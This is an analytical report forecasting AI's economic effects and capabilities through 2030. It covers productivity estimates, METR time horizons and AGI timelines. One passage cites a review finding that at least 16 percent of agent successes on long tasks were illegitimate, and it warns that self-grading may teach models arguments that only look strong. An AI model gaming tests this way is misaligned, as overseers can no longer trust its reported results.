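### The chance of a stall before 2030

A plateau would now start from the AI of late 2026 or later. If progress stopped on New Year's Day 2027, companies would still have three years before 2030 to make today's systems cheaper and learn to use them well. The starting point may be above the level of the public models, since OpenAI's October results came from a model it had not released, as Marcus noted in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026). Both Ruthenis and Carlini expected LLMs to become a normal part of the economy even if they stopped getting much better.

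The probability of a plateau depends on the chance of a stall in each year. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that progress stops in 2027, and the same chance in 2028 and in 2029 if it has not stopped already. The chance that it continues through all three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent. The chance of a stall is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

or about 27 percent. The result is sensitive to the yearly chance:

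| Yearly chance of a stall | Stalls in 2027 | Stalls in 2028 | Stalls in 2029 | Stalls before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 8.1% | 27% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 12.8% | 49% |

The chance of a stall probably rises each year. Companies are already building the data centres that will open in 2027, so a shortage of money or electricity would do more damage in 2029. If the chances in three successive years are 5, 10 and 15 percent, the total is still 27 percent, but the stall is more likely to come late, when AI is more capable.

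The calculation also assumes that a stall lasts until 2030. If a quarter of stalls ended sooner, because somebody found a better method or investors came back, the 27 percent would fall to 20 percent.

Past progress helps somewhat in choosing between the rows. Leading models improved every year from 2021 to 2026. If the yearly chance of a stall had been 20 percent, the probability of six years without one would have been 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. At 5 percent, it would have been 74 percent. The record therefore favours the 5 percent rate by nearly three to one. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because in most of those years companies could still increase their spending several times over without worrying their investors.

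## The case that AI keeps improving while the economy changes slowly

Even if AI improves every year until 2030, output and employment could stay close to their usual trends. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat AI as a technology like electricity and the internet, rather than as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane.

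This view is quite different from the case for a plateau. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared AI to the industrial revolution and expected it to transform the economy even if models stopped improving. But he thinks this will take a couple of decades, because most of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory and a better model will not remove them. The one exception he allows is a sudden break, perhaps caused by self-improving AI, that could make the future unlike the past.

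### Why firms take so long to benefit

Narayanan divides the path from a technology to its economic effects into four stages. In programming, researchers first built models that could write code, and companies then turned those models into products such as coding agents. In the third stage, early users learned that letting an agent work unsupervised was a poor way to build serious software. In the final stage, adaptation, whole firms and industries reorganise around the new tool. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has not really started, even in programming. He speculates that firms might one day have agents write software for each team instead of buying it, which would leave much less for software companies to do.

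Factories went through a similar change with electricity. In an old factory, a single large engine turned a central shaft, and gears and belts carried the power to the machines. Some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little, because the machines still had to stand where the shaft could drive them. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor, so that owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Factories also had to change how they trained and hired workers. Aghion and Bunel (2024) write in *AI and Growth* that the gains came about 30 years after the invention, while Narayanan says it took 40 years to work out the new kind of factory.

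When the gains finally came, they were large but temporary. Aghion and Bunel compare two periods of fast growth in labour productivity, which is output per unit of labour:

| Technology | Growth per year before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) |
| Computers and the internet in the US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) |

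If AI had effects of the same size, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. After three years, output per worker would be 2 to 4 percent higher than otherwise.

History is less helpful on when the gains from AI should begin, because the answer depends on the starting date. Aghion and Bunel choose the 1990s, when machine learning began to displace AI built from hand-written rules. A thirty-year lag would then end about now. If the starting date is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the same lag ends in the 2050s. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technological change happens and only partly about the technology itself. The starting date is an example, since two people who agree on what AI can do today can still differ by a quarter of a century on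 when the gains should begin.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, some economists expected strong progress in AI but little change in economic growth. They pointed to similar lags with electricity, cars and personal computers.

### The work that AI does not speed up

Even a fully reorganised firm would have bottlenecks. A lawyer who spends one hour drafting each contract and one hour checking it finishes four contracts in an eight-hour day. If AI drafts them instantly, the lawyer can finish eight. Better drafting can't raise that number further, because checking now fills the whole day. Economists call this the weak-link argument, since the slowest necessary task limits total output.

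More generally, suppose that AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, and that the product always needs the same mix of tasks. Output per hour of human work is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI cuts the human time needed for half the work to zero, s is 0.5 and k is infinite, so output doubles. The limit on output rises to four times the original level when AI does 75 percent of the work and to ten times when it does 90 percent. If AI did everything, human time would no longer limit output.

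*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it and answering for it if it fails. Past studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time writing code, and Narayanan's own estimate is about a third. The paper cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases.

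These results fit the formula well. If coding became eight times faster, output would rise by 41 percent if coding had been a third of the work and by 28 percent if it had been a quarter. But lines of code and releases are crude measures. AI may write longer programs than necessary, and a release may now contain more improvements than it used to.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect programmers to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. Cheaper software should also increase demand for software, and so for people to oversee its production. Something similar happened in radiology. A decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years, but their numbers have grown even though they use AI enthusiastically. The evidence on software jobs fits this view less well. Federal Reserve economists, whom Narayanan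 and Kapoor cite, find that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

Some bottlenecks lie outside office work. Narayanan points out that clinical trials of a new treatment often take 10 to 15 years. Even if AI designed an excellent drug in 2027, patients would probably not get it before 2037 unless regulators changed the rules or researchers found a faster way to test drugs.

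Weak links alone do not justify a forecast of slow growth. If AI doubled output over ten years, that alone would make the economy grow by about 7 percent a year, more than twice the US average since 1947. To forecast slow growth, one also has to assume that people will use AI for much less than half of all work, or that it will save them little when they do.

### One formula, two very different answers

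The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made both assumptions in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025; working paper 2024). His estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a productivity gain in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by roughly the gain multiplied by that part's share of GDP. For example, if tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP become 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 1 percent fewer resources, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 1 percent.

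For AI, the calculation has four inputs:

TFP gain ≈ E × A × S × L

E is the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, measured by value. A is the share of those tasks on which firms find it worthwhile to use AI. S is the share of labour costs that AI saves on each task, and L is labour's share of the value of those tasks. L is needed because tasks also use things like buildings and equipment, which AI does not make cheaper. If AI saves half the labour cost of a task and labour accounts for 60 percent of the task's total cost, the task becomes only 30 percent cheaper.

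Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and got an answer ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| E: tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| A: share of those on which AI is worth using | 23% | 50% |
| S: labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| L: labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
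| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Average gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

No input differs by more than a factor of 3, but the differences multiply. Most of the gap comes from the share of tasks affected, which differs by a factor of 3, and the share of tasks worth automating, which differs by a factor of 2.2.

The estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks comes from researchers who went through jobs task by task and asked whether language models could greatly reduce the time each task takes. The 60 percent estimate comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The 60 percent is a share of tasks rather than of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the affected tasks are not concentrated in a few industries.

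Both papers base their estimates of the share of tasks worth automating on a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The study found that at the costs of the time, US firms would profit from using AI on 23 percent of the tasks where vision systems could help. Acemoglu used that figure. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which would raise the share to about 50 percent within a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent.

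The savings estimates come from experiments with early AI assistants. Acemoglu averaged a 14 percent gain in customer service and a 40 percent gain in writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel used a later, higher figure of about 25 percent for the same customer service workers and added a study in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left out the programming study because its task was too narrow. This is a fair objection, since we can learn little about a programmer's whole week from an experiment on one short assignment.

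When Aghion and Bunel tried the lowest and highest plausible values of each input, their result ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post on the dispute, cites Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which applies the same framework to data on how people use the company's model Claude. That estimate may be too high for the whole economy, because people presumably use Claude for the tasks it helps with most.

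The effect Acemoglu estimates would be too small to detect by 2030. It would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.2 percent over three years, and TFP growth in a single year often differs from its average by more than that. The effect Aghion and Bunel estimate would raise TFP by about 2 percent over the same period. Added to the usual growth of about 0.9 percent a year, this would be a clear improvement, but most people would probably not notice a sudden change in their daily lives.

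Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, but its error can be small even when AI has large effects. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where people use AI for 30 percent of work tasks, multiplying the inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent, while their full model gives 13.4 percent.

More importantly, the formula covers AI that makes existing goods and services more cheaply, but not AI that helps discover new ones. Aghion and Bunel argue that the first kind raises growth only until the whole economy has adopted it, while AI that produces ideas could raise growth permanently. They add that growth could be lower because a few large companies control the data and computing power that new competitors need.

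The gains may also keep growing after a firm adopts AI. The economists Jones and Tonetti, who studied past automation, argue that a firm that switches a task from people to machines as soon as the costs are equal gains nothing at that moment. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. This supports both sides of the argument, since the benefit in the first year may be tiny, but a single percentage for the cost saving will understate the later gains if AI keeps getting cheaper.

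### What the AI of 2026 does to the inputs

Acemoglu's estimate was reasonable for the AI that researchers could study in 2023. The best evidence on labour savings then came from chatbots that suggested replies or drafted short texts while a person did the rest. An agent that works for hours can save much more of a task's labour cost, provided that checking its work takes much less time than doing the task.

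The share of tasks that AI could affect has very likely risen too, because AI can now use software and carry out long projects. Computing costs are also falling faster than Aghion and Bunel assumed. Epoch AI estimates that chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, which implies that the cost of a given computation falls by about a third annually. Only labour's share of the value does not depend directly on what AI can do.

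Acemoglu accepts that AI models have "impressive capabilities". But in an October 2026 debate, which the economist Joshua Gans published as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. He also objected that people debating AI equate autonomous, goal-driven behaviour with intelligence, although plants and insects behave that way too. He may be right, but that would not justify the old inputs, because a distorted intelligence could still save a great deal of labour on the tasks it does well.

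AI use is also ahead of Acemoglu's projection. His inputs imply that firms will use AI for 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks (20 percent × 23 percent) after ten years. Korinek and colleagues put the figure at about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. The measures differ, but if they are roughly comparable, AI use had reached almost a third of Acemoglu's ten-year level in about a quarter of the time.

Aghion and Bunel's higher estimate may still not come true by 2030, because their inputs also describe the end of a decade. Suppose AI could affect 60 percent of tasks and saves 60 percent of the labour cost wherever people use it, with labour's share at 57 percent. TFP rises by 10.3 percent if firms use it for half of those tasks, but by only 2.1 percent if they use it for a tenth. Better AI makes the speed of adoption more important, because each task a firm hands over saves more.

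### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity

There are good reasons to expect a shorter lag for AI than thirty or forty years. Adopting it does not require anything as slow as rebuilding a factory. Most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, and an agent can often use the same programs that they do. AI can also help with its own adoption, which an electric motor could not, by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records or helping managers plan a reorganisation.

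Some critics go further and deny that AI resembles earlier technologies. *ai is not normal technology* (2026) does accept that AI spreads slowly and that its reliability lags behind its capabilities. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings. If this works for every job, there will be no tasks left that only people can do and that limit how much the rest of the work can speed up.

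That would settle the matter in the long run, but not by 2030. Even after AI learns to check contracts perfectly, the law firm still has a problem if its insurer has not agreed to cover AI's mistakes. Narayanan names other obstacles, including regulations that forbid some uses of AI, old computer systems, and knowledge that professionals have never written down. A company can overcome all of these, but usually not as soon as a better model comes out.

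Unreliability may be the most important obstacle, and the one that better models are most likely to reduce. If an agent succeeds on 70 percent of tasks, a firm can safely give it those tasks as long as they are always the same ones, but if it fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that most tests of agents do not distinguish between these cases. The team measured reliability separately and found that it had risen by only 5 or 10 percentage points over roughly two years, while accuracy had risen dramatically. Narayanan thinks an agent cannot yet be general-purpose, work without supervision and handle high-stakes tasks all at once, though it can combine two of the three.

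Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better AI will not shrink the parts of a job that come before and after the main task is harder to accept. Much of the work of delivering software is testing, and software written by a more reliable agent needs less of it. They reply that people would still have to answer for the result, and that society can use law and professional norms to keep it that way. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, similarly want researchers to build AI that helps workers instead of trying to replace them all. But these are choices, and a country under pressure from competitors could choose differently.

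Later results also count against Narayanan's doubts about AI's creativity. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere near matching the great moments of human insight, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. By the end of November, AI had helped to solve two of the most famous problems in mathematics. His argument about adaptation does not depend on this point, because advances such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis do not settle who is responsible when an AI agent misreads a hospital patient's notes.

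The formula gives a rough estimate of how fast AI use would have to spread to break the trend by 2030. If AI saves 60 percent of labour costs and labour's share is 57 percent, TFP rises by about 0.34 percent for each additional 1 percent of the economy's tasks that people use AI for. To add a full percentage point to TFP growth in each of the next three years, the share of tasks done with AI would have to rise from 1.4 percent to roughly 10 percent. For comparison, Karger and colleagues note that TFP growth rose by 0.6 points during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

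Use would have to almost double every year to reach 10 percent. Growth at that pace is possible, since the number of people who use OpenAI's products each week grew about sixfold between mid-2024 and September 2026. But opening a chatbot account takes a minute, while a firm that gives a tenth of its work to AI has to decide who checks the results, who pays for mistakes and which employees it still needs.

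## The case for human-level reasoning with superhuman knowledge by 2030

Slow adoption would delay the effects of AI, but AI could become far more capable in the meantime. Many people in the field expect that by 2030 it will reason about as well as skilled people on most cognitive tasks and know far more than any of them. The law firm could then have a reviewer that reads a contract as well as its best partner and has also read most of the published work on tax, engineering and medicine. This would only require the methods that companies already use to keep working for about three more years, even if AI does not take over AI research.

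Benjamin Todd sets out the argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article he wrote in March 2025 and updated in October 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. Todd defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. The human-level scenario only requires AI to match skilled people on most tasks, so someone who finds Todd's forecast too bold can still accept that scenario.

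### Why the current methods may keep working

Companies begin by pretraining a model to predict text. According to 80,000 Hours, the computing power used for training has grown more than fourfold each year, while better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together, these increase "effective" compute twelvefold a year. At that rate, a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 by about 2028. The same increase separated GPT-4 from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs. Pretraining has grown more slowly recently because companies found other uses of computing power that improved their models more.

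The most important of these was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer and other people can't, even with half an hour on Google. In late 2024 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to a similar model. The resulting model, o1, scored 70 percent, about as well as the specialists. Reinforcement learning already takes up most of the compute used in training, so it can now expand only as fast as the total.

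Models also do better when they think for longer. GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about a minute, and o1 for about an hour. In 2026 OpenAI's models wrote more than 100 billion tokens while solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. At 300 tokens a minute, the pace Todd assumes for human thought, this would take a person more than 600 years of nonstop thinking.

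Companies have since built these models into agents, which they can train on whole jobs instead of single problems, using reinforcement learning. Researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two, and 80,000 Hours expects at least one more by 2030. Todd thinks the existing sources will last until at least 2028, when shortages of chips, electricity and researchers may begin to slow progress.

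Todd also extrapolates revenue. The leading AI companies earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has more than tripled annually since 2022. If it keeps tripling, it will be about $3.5 trillion at the start of 2030 and reach $10 trillion around the end of that year. Todd thinks a system that earned $10 trillion could probably do most remote work. Revenue is hard to fake, but it reflects adoption as well as capability, so Todd's argument depends on firms adopting AI faster than Narayanan expects.

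Todd very roughly estimates a 40 percent chance that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, a 30 percent chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30 percent chance of everything else. He says these estimates can move by 25 points depending on the day. The 40 percent covers more than the human-level scenario, because it partly assumes that AI will speed up its own development. Even without that speed-up, Todd expects AI that can do year-long programming projects and messier office work lasting days or weeks, which he calls close to AGI.

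### What the heads of the laboratories expect

The heads of the largest AI companies expect something similar or sooner. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI could be no more than a few years from beating people at "essentially everything" if the exponential trend continued. In June Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI "only a few years out". In the autumn of 2024 he was still saying ten years, according to 80,000 Hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI went furthest, saying on a podcast on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes this.

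OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

These people's forecasts deserve some weight because they have seen models that nobody outside their companies has used. But they also use such forecasts to raise money, and Todd himself thinks they are too optimistic. Their statements are also less precise than they sound. "A few years" from June 2026 could mean 2029 or 2031, and Amodei's forecast depends on a trend that may not last.

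### How METR measures the time horizon

The trend most people have in mind is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how task length is measured. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

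An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success on a task of length t, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

GPT-5 had a 50 percent success horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its reliability varied between tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

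The horizon is also not the time an agent can run on its own, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Long tasks in METR's sense are ones where each step depends on the last, such as fixing a complicated program in which every repair uncovers another fault. Doing a thousand one-hour problems in a row therefore does not count as a thousand-hour task.

### Extending the trend to 2030

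According to the British government's figures, the horizon grew 180-fold, from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every 3.1 months. If that pace continued for the 47 months from the last measurement to January 2030, the horizon would double another 15.3 times and reach about 490,000 hours, or 240 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. At half that pace, it would double 7.7 times and reach about 2,400 hours, or 1.2 years of work.

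METR's own fit uses all the leading models since 2023 instead of two points. It gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95 percent interval from 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also warns that its older set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best models had passed that limit by September 2026. These models could do tasks of about three hours with an 80 percent success rate.

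| Basis | Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British figures | 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.1 months | 240 working years |
| Half that pace | 12 hours, February 2026 | 6.1 months | 1.2 working years |
| METR's fit | 12 hours, February 2026 | 129 days | 13 working years |
| METR's fit, from its measuring limit | 16 hours, September 2026 | 129 days | 5.6 working years |
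| METR's fit, at 80 percent success | 3 hours, September 2026 | 129 days | 1 working year |

Nobody could test a model on a task that takes 240 years, so the first row mostly shows how misleading it can be to extrapolate from two points. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few long tasks and often had to estimate how long people would need for them. The same calculation gives about 20 working years in 2030 if the true value was 5.3 hours, and more than 40,000 if it was 66 hours.

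The other end point is a problem too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 of the tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Almost three of the 7.5 doublings in the British figures fall within the 2-to-30-minute range.

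The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size matters little here, because horizons grow by that factor in about five months at the current pace.

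*METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, predicted that growth in the time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power, which it now does. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time at about 210 days. Even if growth slowed sharply to that rate, the horizon would still reach about eight months of work by 2030. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the trend applies to most of the work people do than about its speed.

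### Where the trend may not apply

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR compares its results to what a new employee or a freelancer could do, rather than someone who knows the project well. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Metavert reports that a review found at least 16 percent of the successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

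In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills AI needs for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to test. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

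The result on philosophical arguments matters because Todd's answer to the shortage of checkable problems depends on AI being a good judge. Todd argues that AI can grade its own work, since it is easier to recognise a good strategy than to think of one. If models can't yet tell a strong argument from a weak one as well as people can, training on their grades may teach them to write arguments that only look strong.

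Data from inside the laboratories also suggest a large gap between AI's performance on tests and in practice. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but fail 75 percent of the time at complex code for running models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with horizons based on METR's tests. At 80 percent success, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

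Naam's figures imply that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. He compares this with 26.7 hours, which he estimated from Epoch AI's capability index. 80,000 Hours gives three hours for METR's own tasks, which is still 15 times as long as 12 minutes. Critics have objected that some tasks in a laboratory may be impossible for anyone. If 15 percent were, an agent would need to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, so the 12-minute figure may be too low.

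A 15-fold gap would not matter much if both horizons grew at the same speed. If the 12-minute horizon doubled every 129 days, it would reach about three and a half weeks of work by January 2030. At half that speed, it would reach about five hours, and AI would still need a person to direct it several times a day. Naam finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its own set, according to 80,000 Hours. Four months of data from one company are too little to show whether both horizons are growing at the same speed, but they are the most direct evidence so far on real work.

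Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check. There are signs of progress elsewhere. In a *New York Times* test in March 2026, a majority of people preferred AI's writing to that of Cormac McCarthy and other famous authors. In January the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin thought AI's financial analysis was "garbage" beyond the first few sentences. By May he was describing agents that did in hours or days what had taken people with doctorates weeks or months.

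### What would count as human-level

People use "human-level" to mean different things. The Government Office for Science's middle scenarios require AI to match most people at most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines AGI as doing most economically valuable work at or above human level, while some surveys ask about machines that beat people at every task. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In one survey that the RAND report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all labour. Even people who agree on a definition and look at the same data often reach different conclusions.

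AI's uneven abilities make it harder to choose a definition. AI can now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet it can't design a test that METR's staff would use. Someone who averages over all its abilities could reasonably call it human-level today, while someone who requires every important ability to at least match a skilled person's might still refuse in 2030. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so an average would depend heavily on how each ability was scored.

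The human-level scenario leaves out physical work. An AI could match skilled people on most cognitive tasks without being able to change a dressing or rewire a house. Robots are improving but lag behind AI's cognitive abilities. 80,000 Hours sees perception as a major weakness even for agents that only use a computer. The lack of physical skills also limits what AI can do in science, because someone still has to run the experiments.

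Models' inability to learn on the job is a more serious problem for office work. After a year, a good employee knows which figures in the accounts are unreliable and whom to ask about them. Today's models do not keep updating their parameters as they work, and they need far more examples than people do. They can read notes from earlier jobs, but these help little if nobody wrote down the important part. Todd thinks researchers may solve this problem by 2030, or that longer memory and more pretraining may make up for it. Patel and other sceptics think solving it will take a bigger breakthrough.

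On METR's curve, a model's success rate depends on (t/h)ᵇ, where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80 percent means that (t/h)ᵇ is 0.25. If the 50 percent horizon is 16 hours and the 80 percent horizon is 3 hours, b is about 0.83. For 99 percent success, (t/h)ᵇ has to be about 0.01, so a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person just under four minutes or less.

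This is a rough estimate. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, but it expects that horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others. At that rate, it would grow from four minutes in September 2026 to about a working week by January 2030. At half that rate, it would reach an hour and a half. A surgeon's assistant or an air traffic controller needs to be more than 99 percent reliable, while many office workers make mistakes more often than once in a hundred tasks. "Human-level" reliability therefore depends on the job and on how quickly somebody notices an error.

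### What wide knowledge adds

Even with these weaknesses, AI that reasons only as well as a skilled person would be unlike any person because of how much it knows. o1's results on GPQA Diamond in 2024 were a small example of this. A physicist could match o1 on the physics questions and a chemist could match it on the chemistry questions, but no one person could match it on both.

In 2026 the same breadth helped AI with problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra effectively solved the hardest set of FrontierMath problems in September, little more than a year after the set was released. By then Epoch AI had moved on to 50 unsolved research problems whose answers a program can check, and AI had solved six of them. A mathematician usually knows a few areas well and may never come across a technique from another area that would finish a proof. A model that knows the techniques from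 all these areas can try each in turn. The models also thought for a very long time and could check their answers, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation, but a person with unlimited time would still have had to learn the techniques first.

There is less evidence from other sciences. 80,000 Hours points to AI's predictions of protein structures, new crystals and the weather, but these came mostly from specialised systems, so they are little evidence of what a general model gains from broad knowledge. Todd expects general models to solve open problems in theoretical physics, computer science and the modelling of chemicals and cells within a year or two, because researchers in those fields do most of their work on a computer and can often check the results. Drug trials and materials that have to survive years of use will take longer.

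In ordinary work, wide knowledge could make up for some of what AI lacks. An AI reviewer that knows tax law, construction and insurance may spot a problem in a building contract that three human specialists would each have left to the others. It would help less when the review depends on what a firm's partners have learned about a client over many years, unless someone had written it down.

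## The case that AI research speeds itself up before 2030

AI could reach human level by 2030 while people still do most of the research that improves it. But that research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI is already good at writing code. If AI also took over most of the other work, each new model could help build the next one sooner. This is called recursive self-improvement. People who expect it before 2030 think recent trends are more likely to speed up than to continue at the same pace.

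### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, AI advances during 2027 from fully automating programming to superintelligence, which far exceeds the abilities of the best human experts.

Not all the authors thought this was the most likely timing. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, meaning he thought it was as likely as not to exist by then. The authors now forecast three milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is so capable that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers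 working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029. Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI is 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher 50 percent before 2029. Halstead gives an automated coder 60 percent by January 2030 |
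| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give top-expert-dominating AI 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

Lifland's colleagues include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Brendan Halstead. The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since August, the forecasters have made clear that their forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

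In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised this estimate to 75 percent. That is a good result for such an aggressive scenario, but it provides little evidence about self-improvement, because the scenario's sudden acceleration does not come until 2027.

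The August forecasts from the AI Futures Project relied mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He expected this gain to double every five months, and he expected the automated coder to arrive when programmers were 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

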